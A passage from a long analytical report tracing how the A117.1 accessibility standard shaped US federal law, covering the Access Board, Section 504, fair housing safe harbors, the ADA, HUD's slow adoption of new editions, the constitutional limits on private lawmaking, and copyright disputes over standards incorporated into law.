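Congress had begun to respond before GAO reported. A Senate committee concluded that the government had never adequately enforced the Act, and in September 1973 Congress created the Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board, now called the Access Board, to make sure agencies complied. Its first members were the heads of eight federal agencies, including GSA, HUD, HEW and the Postal Service, or their deputies, so the Board had to oversee its own members' agencies.

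The Board received a complaint in January 1974, two months before it first met. That December, Congress made the Board's orders binding on federal agencies and allowed it to withhold or suspend federal funds for a building that broke the rules. A disabled person still had no explicit right under the Act to sue, but could now complain to a body with power over federal funding. The Board did not issue its first citation against an agency until 1977, and its published history includes no case in which it withheld funds.

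In October 1976 Congress amended the Act along the lines GAO had recommended. The White House aide Cannon (1976) described the bill as "imposing a clear statutory mandate" in *S. 865*, a memo to President Gerald Ford. Agencies now had to set standards and run continuing surveys and investigations. Congress also brought the Postal Service under the Act and extended it to buildings leased on or after January 1, 1977, whether or not they followed federal plans.

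The new lease rule covered leases that the government renewed, and GSA and the Postal Service soon disagreed about whether that included extensions. GSA treated extensions as renewals, but the Postal Service argued that using an option to extend an existing lease was not a renewal because it did not reopen the terms. GAO's *Making Public Buildings Accessible To The Handicapped* (1980), a follow-up to the 1975 audit, reported that about 90 percent of postal buildings were leased and that the question affected between 2,400 and 3,000 of them in the Postal Service's central region alone.

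In 1978 Congress strengthened the Board again, authorizing it to write minimum guidelines for the agencies' standards and allowing its executive director to sue in federal court to enforce its orders. Congress also added 11 seats for members of the public, at least five of them for disabled people, so that public members would outnumber the agencies' members. President Jimmy Carter's administration objected to a public majority and did not appoint the new members until December 1979. The Justice Department had advised that the Board lacked a quorum without at least one of the new members, so the Board could not make major decisions for much of 1979.

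The Board was also short of money. HEW controlled its budget, which stayed at $1 million a year after Congress had authorized $3 million. In early 1979 the Board had 18 staff positions to oversee compliance across the federal government.

### Compliance after the repairs

GAO found that several agencies had better procedures by 1980. GSA's regional coordinators for accessibility had to approve preliminary designs and certify the final drawings, and from November 1977 GSA's standard lease form included all of A117.1 instead of selected parts. HEW gave its reviewers detailed checklists, and the auditors found them completed in both of the recent project files they examined. At Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, an Army engineer noticed that the base had declared a planned building exempt without giving a reason, and made the base add the accessibility features.

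Self-certification was still unreliable. The Labor Department paid for state employment offices and required each state to certify that the space it rented was accessible. The Board inspected nine of these offices in the Chicago area, and none complied. Three had wrongly certified that they did, and three others had promised that they would. The department's regional office approved a later request on which an official had written that the premises did not meet disabled people's needs and that no disabled people were expected to use them. GAO explained in testimony to a House subcommittee that nobody at the department checked whether the certificates were true (McCormick, 1980, *Making Public Buildings Accessible to the Handicapped*).

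GSA had similar trouble with records. About two-thirds of the 25 agencies it expected to report on their buildings did not. In its San Francisco office, seven of nine recent lease files lacked the certificate of compliance.

The government still did not know how many of its buildings complied. In October 1978, the Board began a review of more than 1,100 buildings, but it had to choose them from agency lists that often did not show whether the Act applied. In San Francisco and Dallas, the Act covered only 6 of the 34 GSA buildings the Board reviewed and none of the 11 postal buildings. The Board had deliberately chosen some of the buildings the Act did not cover because many people used them. The review could identify barriers but not produce a compliance rate comparable with the 1974 figures.

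GSA's current standard under the Act took effect in May 2006, replacing the uniform federal standards of 1984. Recent evidence comes from audits of single buildings. For *Fire Safety and Accessibility Deficiencies at the GSA Headquarters Building* (2024), auditors from GSA's Office of Inspector General looked at 35 restrooms that GSA had designated as wheelchair-accessible in its own Washington headquarters. They judged that 29 had doors too heavy to open with one hand, and they found trash cans obstructing the entrances of 23. The handrail on the wheelchair ramp at the building's entrance had rusted away from its base.

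Many of these are maintenance problems. Even a perfect review of the architect's drawings would not have caught a trash can in a doorway or a rusted handrail. GSA's accessibility specialist told the auditors that staff could adjust the doors.

At the Jacob K. Javits Federal Building in New York, the largest federal building outside the Washington area, wheelchair users could use four of the five entrances. Two of those four lacked a sign marking them as accessible, and the fifth had no sign directing people to an accessible entrance, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Accessibility Deficiencies at the Jacob K. Javits Federal Building* (2025). A second-floor public restroom was not accessible and had no sign directing people to one that was accessible.

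The two buildings are not a representative sample of the more than 8,300 that GSA owns or leases. The auditors picked the New York building because it is busy, and they went to the headquarters after an anonymous employee complained about its fire doors. The faults they found are mostly less severe than the missing entrances of 1974, although record-keeping is still weak. An official in New York told the auditors that GSA could not afford to catalog and fix every violation in the building at once. Instead, it generally sets aside 20 percent of alteration funds to improve access over time. The auditors warned that the missing signs could expose the government to legal action and to the loss of federal funds for the building, the penalty that Congress created in 1974.

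## How disability civil rights laws adopted the standard's requirements

The Architectural Barriers Act covered only buildings that the federal government owned, leased or helped to pay for. Congress went further with three civil rights laws, under which an inaccessible building can count as discrimination against disabled people. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers organizations that receive federal money, the Fair Housing Amendments Act of 1988 covers new apartment buildings, and the ADA of 1990 covers state and local governments and most private businesses. The measurements required under all three came largely from A117.1, but the standard had a different legal role in each, which affected how easily a disabled person could prove a violation.

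### Section 504 and the 1961 edition

Section 504 prohibits disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, such as those run by universities, hospitals and school districts. Congress put no measurements in the law, so HEW supplied them in regulations that took effect on June 3, 1977. Anything a recipient began building after that date had to be "readily accessible to and usable by" disabled people.

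HEW avoided the vague cutoff in GSA's 1969 rule by choosing a test that anyone could check. The Department of Education's *Appendix A to 34 CFR Part 104*, which contains the official analysis of the rule, explains that construction counted as begun when the builder broke ground. The rule also covered alterations, but only if the work could improve access. For example, a college that altered a doorway had to make it wide enough for a wheelchair, but the requirement did not apply to work on a ceiling.

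HEW incorporated A117.1 by reference as a safe harbor. A recipient that followed the standard complied with the rule, while one that used another method had to provide clearly equivalent access. The Department of Education later took over HEW's rule for schools and colleges. Its *Discrimination on the Basis of Disability in Federally Assisted Programs and Activities* confirms that the rule has always included a design standard on these terms.

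The regulation cited A117.1-1961 (R1971), the 1961 edition as reaffirmed ("R") without changes in 1971, so the new civil rights duty relied on sixteen-year-old text. Neither the regulation nor the standard could settle a disagreement between a university and its disabled students about what counted as an "appropriate number" of accessible toilet rooms.

The 1961 edition still has legal effect. The current rule for health and human services programs, in eCFR's *§ 84.23 New construction and alterations*, applies it to work that began between June 1977 and January 1991. For example, if a county started building a clinic in 1985, a ramp with a slope of 1 in 12 meets the 1961 limit and can stay. If the slope is 1 in 10, the county must now bring the ramp up to the 2010 ADA standards, which also apply to any clinic begun since May 2025.

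### How federal agencies rewrote the text

In August 1982, the Access Board issued the minimum guidelines that Congress had authorized four years earlier. Until then, the Board had used voluntary standards to enforce the Architectural Barriers Act. The Board describes the guidelines as the federal government's first comprehensive set of accessibility requirements. The binding standards of GSA, HUD, the Defense Department and the Postal Service had to be at least as strict as the guidelines.

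Each of these four agencies had its own standard. In June 1981 the White House budget director asked them to join a task force with the Board, and in 1984 they published the Uniform Federal Accessibility Standards. According to the Federal Register, the agencies wanted to meet the Board's guidelines while staying as close as possible to A117.1-1980. The Council of American Building Officials had recommended that edition for state and local building codes, so an architect could use mostly the same measurements for a post office and a private office block.

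A117.1-1980 also filled gaps in the Board's guidelines. The Board had put off some requirements for elevators and signs until it had more research. The agencies considered elevator rules essential, so they took them from A117.1-1980. They left other subjects blank, including windows and the force needed to open an exterior door.

The agencies received 65 comments on their draft, according to their notice in the Federal Register. Almost a third of the commenters supported one federal standard. Two objected that the draft did too little for disabled people, one objected that it cost too much, and another objected that it required too many accessible parking spaces and dwellings. The agencies took these conflicting objections as a sign that their standard was balanced. Four objections are weak evidence for that, and only ten organizations of or for disabled people had commented.

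The four agencies adopted the new text between August 1984 and May 1985. In January 1991 the Education Department and other agencies also adopted it for Section 504, so that a university with several federal grants would not have to satisfy conflicting standards. After that, the 1961 edition applied only to older work.

### The fair housing law's optional standard

The Fair Housing Amendments Act applies even to private builders who take no federal money. It covers buildings that have at least four dwellings and were built for first occupancy after March 13, 1991. If the building has an elevator, every unit must comply. Otherwise, only the ground-floor units must comply, and a row of two-story townhouses is usually exempt. HUD and the Department of Justice's *Accessibility (Design and Construction) Requirements for Covered Multifamily Dwellings* (2013) explains these rules.

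Congress described the required features in general terms. Kitchens and bathrooms, for example, must be "usable" so that a person in a wheelchair can "maneuver about the space", but the law gives no dimensions. A developer can take dimensions from A117.1, because complying with it "suffices" for the features inside an apartment. A developer can also comply by following a state or local law that incorporates the federal requirements.

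*No Handicapped People Allowed* (Jeter, 2016) traces this arrangement to a compromise. Senator Tom Harkin said the amendment resulted from "lengthy negotiations" between disabled people's representatives and architects, builders and managers. The home builders' association and the American Institute of Architects supported it. The House committee wanted developers to be free to find "other creative methods" of meeting the standards.

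This freedom made violations harder to prove. In 1991 HUD published its own guidelines as another safe harbor and assured worried developers that it had no authority to impose one national set of standards. In 2008 it took the firmer position that proof of a violation of its guidelines would create a presumption of discrimination, which the developer could rebut by showing that the building met another recognized, comparable and objective standard. HUD then recognized ten safe harbors, and it now recognizes 15, according to its *Fair Housing*.

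Courts disagreed about whether developers had to follow any measured standard. Some accepted HUD's approach, while others let a developer call an expert to testify that the apartments were generally usable. In a Texas case, one expert relied on a "roll-thru", in which an able-bodied person moved around the property in a wheelchair. Adler and Pierman had warned designers against much the same method in 1981.

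Jeter argues that courts should treat HUD's safe harbors as a minimum, because otherwise accessibility becomes "a matter of opinion" and the same dispute can return to court with each new building. But the developers have a strong textual argument, because Congress made compliance with A117.1 sufficient but not compulsory. HUD itself said in 1991 that its guidelines were not minimum requirements. Jeter's argument relies partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so that part of the argument no longer holds.

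### How the ADA arrived at the same measurements

Congress took a less direct route in the ADA. It gave the Access Board nine months to issue minimum guidelines supplementing those of 1982 (*42 USC 12204*), and it required the Attorney General to issue standards consistent with the Board's guidelines. The Board published them on July 26, 1991, three months late, and the Justice Department adopted them as binding standards the same day.

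A117.1 entered the process at the Board's stage. Sections 4.2 to 4.35 of the Department of Justice's *ADA Standards for Accessible Design* (1991) cover technical matters such as ramps, doors and toilets, and are the same as A117.1-1980 except where changes are marked. These sections required a toilet stall 60 inches wide in each new restroom, which addressed the old complaint that 36 inches was too narrow.

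The scoping provisions could not come from A117.1, which had none. Some came from the federal building rules. For example, the 1991 parking table has the same numbers as the 1984 federal table. The Board added a requirement that one in every eight accessible spaces have room for a van with a wheelchair lift.

Unlike an apartment developer, the builder of a new store or hotel must follow the federal measurements unless another design gives "substantially equivalent or greater access". Jeter points out that the ADA and the fair housing law can both apply to one apartment complex. The ADA covers the leasing office because it is open to the public, while the fair housing law covers the apartments. A judge could resolve a dispute about the office door by measuring it, but could have to hear conflicting expert testimony about whether the kitchens are usable.

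### The 1991 dispute over using the private standard

Many business groups told the Justice Department that the requirements in the Board's guidelines were rigid, impractical and too high, and that Congress had authorized only "minimum" guidelines. They asked the department to adopt A117.1's technical provisions instead, along with scoping provisions that a board representing the model building codes was drafting. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C* (1991) records their arguments and the department's reply.

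The business groups argued that building professionals already knew and accepted A117.1, and that both private documents came from a consensus process. The federal guidelines had no regular review cycle, so they would go out of date. State and local governments were also unlikely to copy them into building codes. With one shared standard, local officials could check accessibility during their ordinary review of building plans.

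The department agreed that a single standard, or at least consistent ones, would help, and promised to work toward that. But it said, "Neither the Department nor the Board can adopt private requirements wholesale." It had to follow the ADA and the federal laws on rulemaking and advisory committees. The private drafts were also unfinished, although the Board had used their wording where it was consistent with the ADA. The department explained that "minimum" meant a floor for later standards, not a low level of access. The ADA's legislative history ruled out anything weaker than the 1982 guidelines.

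The department's appeal to rulemaking law is the weaker part of its answer. HEW had incorporated A117.1 in 1977, and federal agencies often incorporate private standards through ordinary rulemaking. The department's better reason was that it could not know whether the private documents, once finished, would meet the ADA's minimum requirements.

The objectors won some changes. The Board had proposed a rule that would often have required every public entrance to be accessible, but it settled for at least half. It also cut the required share of accessible hotel rooms from 5 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Other rules became stricter. A building now had to provide a text telephone for deaf people if it had four pay phones, rather than six.

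A Department of Justice review from about October 1995 supports the department's caution. It compared the ADA standards with A117.1-1992 and the building-code board's scoping provisions, and found many provisions that were not equivalent. Most of the substantial gaps were in scoping. The board's provisions required one accessible hotel room for the first 30 rooms and one more for each additional 100 or part of 100. A 200-room hotel would need three, half of them with showers that a wheelchair can roll into. Under the ADA, the same hotel needed eight accessible rooms, including two with roll-in showers.

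Some of the technical provisions were weaker too. A117.1-1992 allowed ramps steeper than 1 in 12 in new buildings, while the ADA allowed them only in alterations. But the department used its own standards as the benchmark, so a difference did not always mean that A117.1-1992 was worse. For example, it required more clear floor space in some toilet rooms.

### Certification of local building codes

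In 1991, some commenters had suggested a compromise in which the department would declare that any building meeting the private standards also met the ADA. This would have been a safe harbor much like the one in the fair housing law. The department declined and pointed to a procedure that Congress had already put in the ADA.

A state or local government can ask the Justice Department to certify that its building code meets or exceeds the ADA's requirements. The department consults the Access Board and holds a public hearing before it decides. If someone later sues over a building that follows a certified code, the owner can use the certification as evidence of compliance, though the other side may rebut it.

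A city inspector checks a new store against the city's code and has no power to enforce the ADA. If the code allows a steeper ramp than the ADA does, the store can pass inspection and still lose in court. Certification reduces this risk because an inspector using a certified code checks nearly the same requirements that a judge would apply. This gives the business groups what they wanted from a shared standard, while the federal government keeps control of the content.

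The Justice Department hoped that its 1995 review would lead to a model code equivalent to the ADA, because it could then more quickly review applications from states that used the model. It also warned that it could not certify a building code's provisions for waivers. Local officials could still excuse a building from their own code, but not from the ADA.

### Duties on private owners, and who can enforce them

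The ADA applied to shops, restaurants, hotels, theaters and offices even if they had no connection to the government. It also covered existing buildings, where owners of businesses open to the public must remove barriers when this is "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense. This duty continues over time, so a step that a shop cannot afford to replace this year may become a violation when its finances improve.

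Private buildings also got an exemption that federal buildings did not have. A new private building needs no elevator if it has fewer than three stories or less than 3,000 square feet on each story, unless it is a shopping center, a doctor's office or something similar. The Education Department let schools and colleges use the 1991 ADA standards, but not this exemption.

The larger change was in enforcement. Unlike the Architectural Barriers Act, the civil rights laws allow private suits, although what a successful plaintiff can win varies from one law to another.

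| Law | Role of A117.1 | What a disabled person can win in court | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural Barriers Act (1968) | Agencies adopted it as their standard | No explicit right to sue | The Access Board can order compliance and withhold funds |
| Section 504 (1973) | Safe harbor, later replaced by federal text | A court order and, for intentional discrimination, some damages | The funding agency can cut off money |
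| Fair Housing Amendments Act (1988) | Safe harbor named in the law | A court order, damages and legal fees | HUD can pursue complaints, and the Justice Department can sue over a pattern of violations |
| ADA, private businesses (1990) | Source of most technical provisions | A court order and legal fees, but no damages | The Justice Department can seek damages for victims and civil penalties |

A person must bring a fair housing suit within two years of the violation. Jeter notes that a disabled tenant may not discover a new building's faults within that time, in which case the private right to sue is of little use.

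Business owners have long complained that private suits reward lawyers for finding minor faults. Because the ADA standards are numerical, a plaintiff can prove a violation by showing that a mirror hangs slightly too high, and the owner may then have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Owners argue that many of them settle because settling costs less than defending a suit, whether or not the fault kept anyone out. In California, an ADA violation also violates state civil rights law, which provides for at least $4,000 in damages. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required disabled people to notify a business and give it time to act before suing over a barrier, but it did not become law.

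Disability groups replied that owners had known their duties since 1990 and would have little reason to act before receiving a notice. They also pointed out that the ADA gives private plaintiffs no damages, so the problem of lawsuits brought for money comes from state law. Small faults can also matter a great deal to the people who encounter them. In its 1995 review, the Justice Department objected to a provision in a private standard that allowed a 2½-inch gap behind a shower seat instead of 1½ inches, because someone's arm could slip through while they were moving onto the seat.

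Both sides have a point, since a one-inch error may be trivial in one place and dangerous in another. The 1991 standards allow for normal building tolerances, which should protect owners from suits over the smallest deviations. A notice rule would spare owners who made honest mistakes, but also weaken the main reason to build correctly without being asked.

### Evidence on compliance

The best early evidence on the ADA comes from GAO's *Americans With Disabilities Act* (1994). GAO's staff visited randomly selected businesses and government buildings in 11 cities and checked up to 431 features in each. They visited 231 places in January 1992, just before the access rules took effect, then 322 in August 1992 and 276 in April 1993. During each round, GAO also asked the managers what they had done about access and surveyed disabled people about the barriers they met.

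| Measure | January 1992 | April 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of features that met the ADA guidelines | 67% | 74% |
| Share of disabled respondents who did not often find the listed features a barrier | 72% | 82% |
| Barriers that were both widespread and often reported | 13 | 7 |

The inspections and the survey both showed improvement, which makes it more believable, but the improvement was modest. By April 1993, about half of the managers had removed no barriers, and half had no specific plans to remove any. Some who did have plans were about to waste money, because 35 percent of the planned changes were to features that already met the guidelines.

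GAO did not measure legal compliance. An old shop can fail to meet the guidelines without breaking the law if removing a barrier would be too difficult or expensive. GAO also left out small businesses that did not yet face civil penalties. It found its disabled respondents through the mailing lists of disability organizations, so the respondents may not represent disabled people as a whole.

More recent evidence comes from schools, which have had duties under Section 504 since 1977. For a 2020 report, GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of school districts. In 63 percent of districts, at least a quarter of the facilities were not physically accessible, according to Disability Scoop's *Majority Of School Districts Not Accessible For Students With Disabilities* (2020). In 17 percent, some schools typically did not serve students with physical disabilities because of barriers in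 the buildings. The problems included steep ramps and hard-to-use door handles, both of which A117.1-1961 had addressed. Many of these buildings may be older than the rules for new construction, so the figures do not show that districts broke those rules.

The evidence on housing is harder to interpret. A 2003 HUD study scored apartment buildings on how much of each fair housing requirement they met, and the results looked fairly good. Schwemm, a law professor whom Jeter cites, objected that a building could meet more than 80 percent of the items and still violate every requirement. In 2004, HUD sent pairs of testers, one of whom used a wheelchair, to advertised rentals in Chicago. They found that 36 percent of the properties were "inaccessible for people in wheelchairs to even visit". HUD did not work out how many of these properties the law covered, so the figure measures access rather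 than compliance.

Few people complain to the government about how apartments are designed. In fiscal year 2013, HUD and its partner agencies received 4,429 disability complaints, and Jeter reports that only 114 complaints that year concerned design and construction. But one case can involve thousands of homes. In September 2015, the Justice Department sued the owners and developers of 71 apartment complexes in four southern states, alleging barriers such as steps at building entrances and too little space in kitchens and bathrooms. The complexes had more than 4,000 units, and the law covered about 2,700 of them.

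### How much came from the earlier building rules

GAO's first round of visits suggests that much of the improvement in access came before the ADA took effect. On average, 67 percent of the features already met the guidelines in January 1992, and the share rose by only seven percentage points over the next 15 months. Some owners may have acted early, after Congress passed the ADA in July 1990, but 18 months is too short for early changes to account for most of the 67 percent.

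The Architectural Barriers Act could not have directly caused most of this, because it did not apply to privately funded shops and hotels. State laws and building codes are a more likely cause. All 50 states had some accessibility requirement by 1974, and most of their standards drew on A117.1-1961. Some features would have met the guidelines anyway, because builders often make doors and corridors wide for other reasons. GAO did not try to separate these causes.

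The federal government did not set a strong example either. In its 1975 audit, GAO had found barriers in every federally financed building it inspected. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Disability Rights Mandates* (1989) reported that compliance varied about as much among federal agencies as among the states, with some agencies exemplary and others poor, and that nobody was measuring it precisely.

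The building rules contributed more to the content of the ADA. Congress had created the Access Board to enforce them, and the Board's 1982 guidelines became the minimum for the ADA standards. Federal agencies had also spent years turning A117.1, a private standard without scoping provisions, into rules that a court could apply. Without that work, the Board could hardly have produced detailed guidelines for millions of private buildings within a year of the ADA's passage.

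The ADA's effect is easiest to see in schools, because it did not change their accessibility requirements. In a survey from the mid-1990s, GAO found that 53 percent of schools had spent a total of $1.5 billion on access in the previous three years. Schools estimated that they would need another $5.2 billion over the next three. GAO had no comparable figures from before the ADA, so it could not show that the law caused this spending. But it concluded that the ADA had drawn attention to a need that schools had been legally required to address since 1977.

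## Why the law fixes on one edition, and the limits on borrowing private standards

The committee behind A117.1 has revised the standard eight times since 1961, but a revision does not change the federal civil rights rules that borrow from it. An agency first has to decide whether to adopt the new text, and HUD once took more than ten years to do so. In the meantime, builders can keep using measurements that the committee has replaced. Adopting each revision automatically would end the wait, but it might be unconstitutional.

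### Why a new edition does not update the law

Under 1 CFR part 51, the regulations on incorporation by reference, an agency incorporates only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. To adopt a later edition, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and ask the director for approval again.

HUD's *Fair Housing Act Design and Construction Requirements; Adoption of Additional Safe Harbors* (2020), which adopted A117.1-2009, confirms that HUD would need another rulemaking to codify any later edition. HUD also declined to incorporate interpretations of the standard by its publisher, the International Code Council. The publisher therefore cannot change the federal rule by revising the standard or interpreting it.

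Federal policy nevertheless encourages agencies to borrow private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, enacted in 1996, requires them to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, and the White House budget office gives instructions for doing so in Circular A-119. The circular encourages officials to sit on private committees. Since 2016 it has also directed agencies to keep the standards they have incorporated up to date, but it sets no penalty for those that fall behind.

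HUD is a member of the A117 committee, so its staff can follow the drafting of a new edition long before it is published. Even so, HUD has often been slow to accept new editions.

### How long HUD took to recognize each edition

Congress named A117.1 in the 1988 fair housing law without giving a year, so HUD had to choose an edition. Members of the public asked it to specify one and to add later editions through rulemaking. In January 1989 HUD chose the 1986 edition, which was then current.

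| Edition of A117.1 | HUD first accepted it | HUD added it to its regulation | Years from edition to first acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | January 1989 | January 1989 | 3 |
| 1992 | March 2000 | October 2008 | 8 |
| 1998 | March 2000 | October 2008 | 2 |
| 2003 | July 2007 | October 2008 | 4 |
| 2009 | December 2020 | December 2020 | 11 |
| 2017 | Not by spring 2026 | Not by spring 2026 | 9 so far |

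The middle editions have two dates because HUD first accepted them in reports on model building codes and later added them to the regulation. HUD proposed the addition in *Design and Construction Requirements; Compliance With ANSI A117.1 Standards* (2007) and made it in a final rule of the same title (2008).

The formal procedure explains little of the longest delay. The 2009 edition received final approval in October 2010, but HUD did not propose recognizing it until January 2020, more than nine years later. The rulemaking then took 11 months, ending in December 2020. Opposition does not explain the wait either, since HUD received 60 comments, many strongly in favor, and made no substantive changes.

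HUD agreed with commenters that it could act faster, and it set up a shorter procedure in the same 2020 rule. It can now propose a new safe harbor in a notice, allow at least 30 days for comment, and publish a final notice. Builders can rely on the safe harbor from then on, and HUD can add it to the regulation later. Each notice must still name a particular document, so new editions do not become safe harbors automatically.

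The change was smaller than it looked, because an earlier version of the regulation, HUD's *24 CFR Part 100*, already let HUD recognize any safe harbor by announcing it in the Federal Register, with no minimum comment period. HUD could have recognized the 2009 edition that way.

The International Code Council welcomed the new, shorter procedure and said it would soon ask HUD to review the 2017 edition. Five years after the procedure took effect, HUD had not proposed to recognize that edition, according to *Using the 2021 or 2024 IBC?*, a guide by the building consultants Steven Winter Associates.

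The delay creates extra work for architects. Many cities and states base their building codes on the International Building Code, a model code from the same publisher. Its 2021 and 2024 editions refer to A117.1-2017. An architect in a city that has adopted either edition must follow A117.1-2017 to get a permit, and a different document to get HUD's safe harbor. HUD also requires a builder to follow one safe harbor in full. A builder who combines provisions from several, or gets a waiver from a local official, may have to find another way to prove that the apartments comply with the law.

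Following the newest edition can even cause a violation. If an apartment's only place to bathe is a shower, every safe harbor HUD has approved requires it to be at least 36 by 36 inches. The 2017 edition also allows 30 by 44 inches. Steven Winter Associates warns that a developer who installs the shallower shower would not comply with the fair housing law, even though the city's inspector could correctly approve it.

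But the shower is also a reason for HUD to read each edition before accepting it. With a dynamic reference, the smaller depth would have become acceptable under federal law as soon as the committee published it. HUD's reviews of the model building code have found other problems. It accepted the 2003 code only on the condition that the publisher send out a statement clarifying that buildings needed an accessible pedestrian route from the edge of the site. The 2006 code was printed with text missing from one of its accessibility sections.

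HUD has also never retired an edition. In 2007 it asked whether it should stop accepting the older ones. One commenter thought only the 2003 edition satisfied the law, while some in the building industry wanted HUD to accept only the 1986 edition. HUD kept all four, partly because state and local governments update their codes on their own schedules. A developer can therefore still build apartments to the 1986 text. If HUD recognized the 2017 edition, architects would avoid some double work, but developers would not have to build larger bathrooms.

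### The gap between the 1991 and 2010 ADA standards

The ADA has no such choice of editions, so a delay in updating its standards delays changes to the mandatory minimum. In 1991 business groups correctly warned the Justice Department that its text would go out of date because it had no regular review cycle. The department did not publish new standards until September 2010, and builders did not have to follow them until March 2012. For more than twenty years, the technical provisions for new shops and hotels came largely from A117.1-1980.

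The Access Board finished the new guidelines in July 2004. GSA put them into effect for federal buildings in May 2006, while the Justice Department did not publish its version until 2010. The department's rules covered millions of private businesses, which may have made the decision harder, but both agencies had the finished text at the same time. The 2010 standards are still in force.

### What old measurements cost wheelchair users

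The 2010 ADA standards provide for a turning circle 60 inches across so that someone in a wheelchair can turn around in a space such as a restroom. The 1961 committee gave the same figure as the average space a wheelchair needs to turn. A117.1-2017 requires 67 inches in new buildings but keeps 60 inches for existing ones. The larger circle takes up about a quarter more floor area.

The committee had new research to draw on. The IDeA Center's *Anthropometry of Wheeled Mobility Project*, a study from a design research center at the University at Buffalo, reports that the measurements behind the 1998 edition came from research on about 60 wheelchair users between 1974 and 1978. Wheelchairs had changed since then, and more people were using powered chairs and scooters. The center began measuring people in 2000, and the Access Board paid to expand the study from 2006. The final sample had 495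 people who used manual wheelchairs, powered wheelchairs or scooters.

In one of the study's tests, the researchers measured how wide a passage people needed to make a right-angle turn. Federal standards require 36 inches, which was enough for fewer than 80 percent of the manual and powered wheelchair users in the sample. The researchers recommended 39 inches, which would have been enough for at least 95 percent.

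Most of their recommendations would add two to six inches to existing dimensions, at little cost in a new building. They expected a few measurements, including the space for a full turn, to have much broader implications.

These percentages do not describe American wheelchair users in general. The researchers recruited many people with powered chairs to measure that group well. The sample was also younger and somewhat more male than the national population of users, partly because two of the sites recruited through veterans' hospitals. If powered chairs need more room than manual ones, the study overstates the share of all users who would get stuck. The study is still much better evidence than measurements of 60 people in the 1970s.

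The legal process caused only part of the delay. The study took about ten years, and the committee published its next edition seven years after that. Local governments can also move before federal agencies do. If a city has adopted the 2021 or 2024 model code without changing that provision, a new office building there must have the 67-inch circle, whatever the ADA allows. People in places with older codes, where 60 inches is still enough, lose the most.

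The International Code Council finished reviewing the newest edition, A117.1-2026, in March 2026, submitted it for ANSI approval and planned to publish it in late summer or early fall. It intends to issue a new edition every three years after that. If HUD took another 11 years to recognize an edition, three more could appear in the meantime. A delay that long would do more damage to an AI standard, because AI changes much faster than wheelchairs do.

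### The constitutional objection to private lawmaking

A dynamic reference would avoid these delays but raises a constitutional problem. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. A private committee that could change a binding rule would be using that power, even though no voters elected its members and no official appointed them. Some members might also profit from the rules they write. Elevator makers, for example, sat on the 1961 committee and would have gained from a rule requiring more elevators.

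In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a private document. The court reasoned that if legislators wanted one of the code's rules, they could copy it into a bill and vote on it.

The leading federal case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Their agreement bound everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down because it gave private parties power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own.

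Congress then passed a new law, which the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins* (1940). Coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Since then, federal courts have generally asked whether the private body works under an agency that makes the final decision.

The Court took the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, schools and others. A private nonprofit company estimates how much the program will need each quarter. Challengers argued that the commission approved the company's figures almost automatically. The justices voted six to three to uphold the arrangement, because the company advises the commission, which has the final authority.

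*Texas v. Rettig*, a 2021 federal appeals court decision, is closer to the case of A117.1. Federal health officials required actuaries to certify the rates that states paid certain Medicaid insurers, and to follow a private board's standards in doing so. The court upheld the rule because the federal agency reviewed the results and kept the power to approve them. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but three justices wrote that it raised an important question. The law on private standards is therefore less settled than one might assume from the long use of A117.1.

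A static reference largely answers the constitutional objection. When HUD adopted the 2009 edition, its staff compared an existing text with the fair housing law and found nothing in it that provided less access than the law did. The committee could not change that text afterwards. It acted like an outside expert whose draft a legislature decides to enact.

A safe harbor helps in a different way, because the binding duty comes from the statute, not the private standard. But even an optional standard could shift power to the committee if it updated automatically. By allowing a shallower shower, the committee would then have relaxed what developers must do to comply with the statute.

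Agency review deals with that risk, provided the agency can refuse a new edition. The 2025 ruling suggests courts will look mainly at whether an agency has the final say, and less at how carefully it uses that power. An agency could probably approve new editions much faster than HUD does without breaking the constitutional rule. Approving an edition without reading it carefully would be lawful in many cases, but it would let through mistakes like the missing text of 2006.

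### Who owns a standard that has become law

Even with static reference, people may have to pay to read the law. The ADA standards are free because the Justice Department printed them itself, but a private publisher still owns and sells any standard that an agency only incorporates by reference. HUD directs readers to a free online copy of A117.1-2009, but they must register and can only view it on screen. A printed copy of the International Code Council's *ICC A117.1-2026 Standard for Accessible and Usable Buildings and Facilities* (2026) has a list price of $68.

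Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal documents online, tested the publishers' rights by posting hundreds of private standards. ASTM International, which writes technical standards for many industries, and two other standards bodies sued in 2013. They won in the trial court in 2017, but an appeals court in Washington, D.C. sent the case back in 2018. The trial court then ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post 184 standards that governments had incorporated into law. The appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the posting was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

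A second appeals court has since extended this reasoning to a business. UpCodes, which runs a searchable library of building codes, began posting ASTM standards in April 2024. Users can read them for free, and UpCodes charges for extra tools. ASTM asked for an order to stop the posting until the case was decided. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused the order on April 7, 2026, in an opinion by Restrepo (2026), *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*.

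The ten standards in that case became law indirectly. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which requires steel pipe piles to meet an ASTM standard called A252, so builders there must follow A252 even though its text is not in the city's code. A117.1 becomes local law in the same way, so the ruling probably matters for it too.

The court weighed the four factors that Congress set for fair use:

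- **Purpose:** ASTM publishes standards as current best practice, whereas UpCodes posts them as law and shows old versions when those are the ones a city has adopted.
- **Type of work:** Copyright protects technical standards less strongly than fiction.
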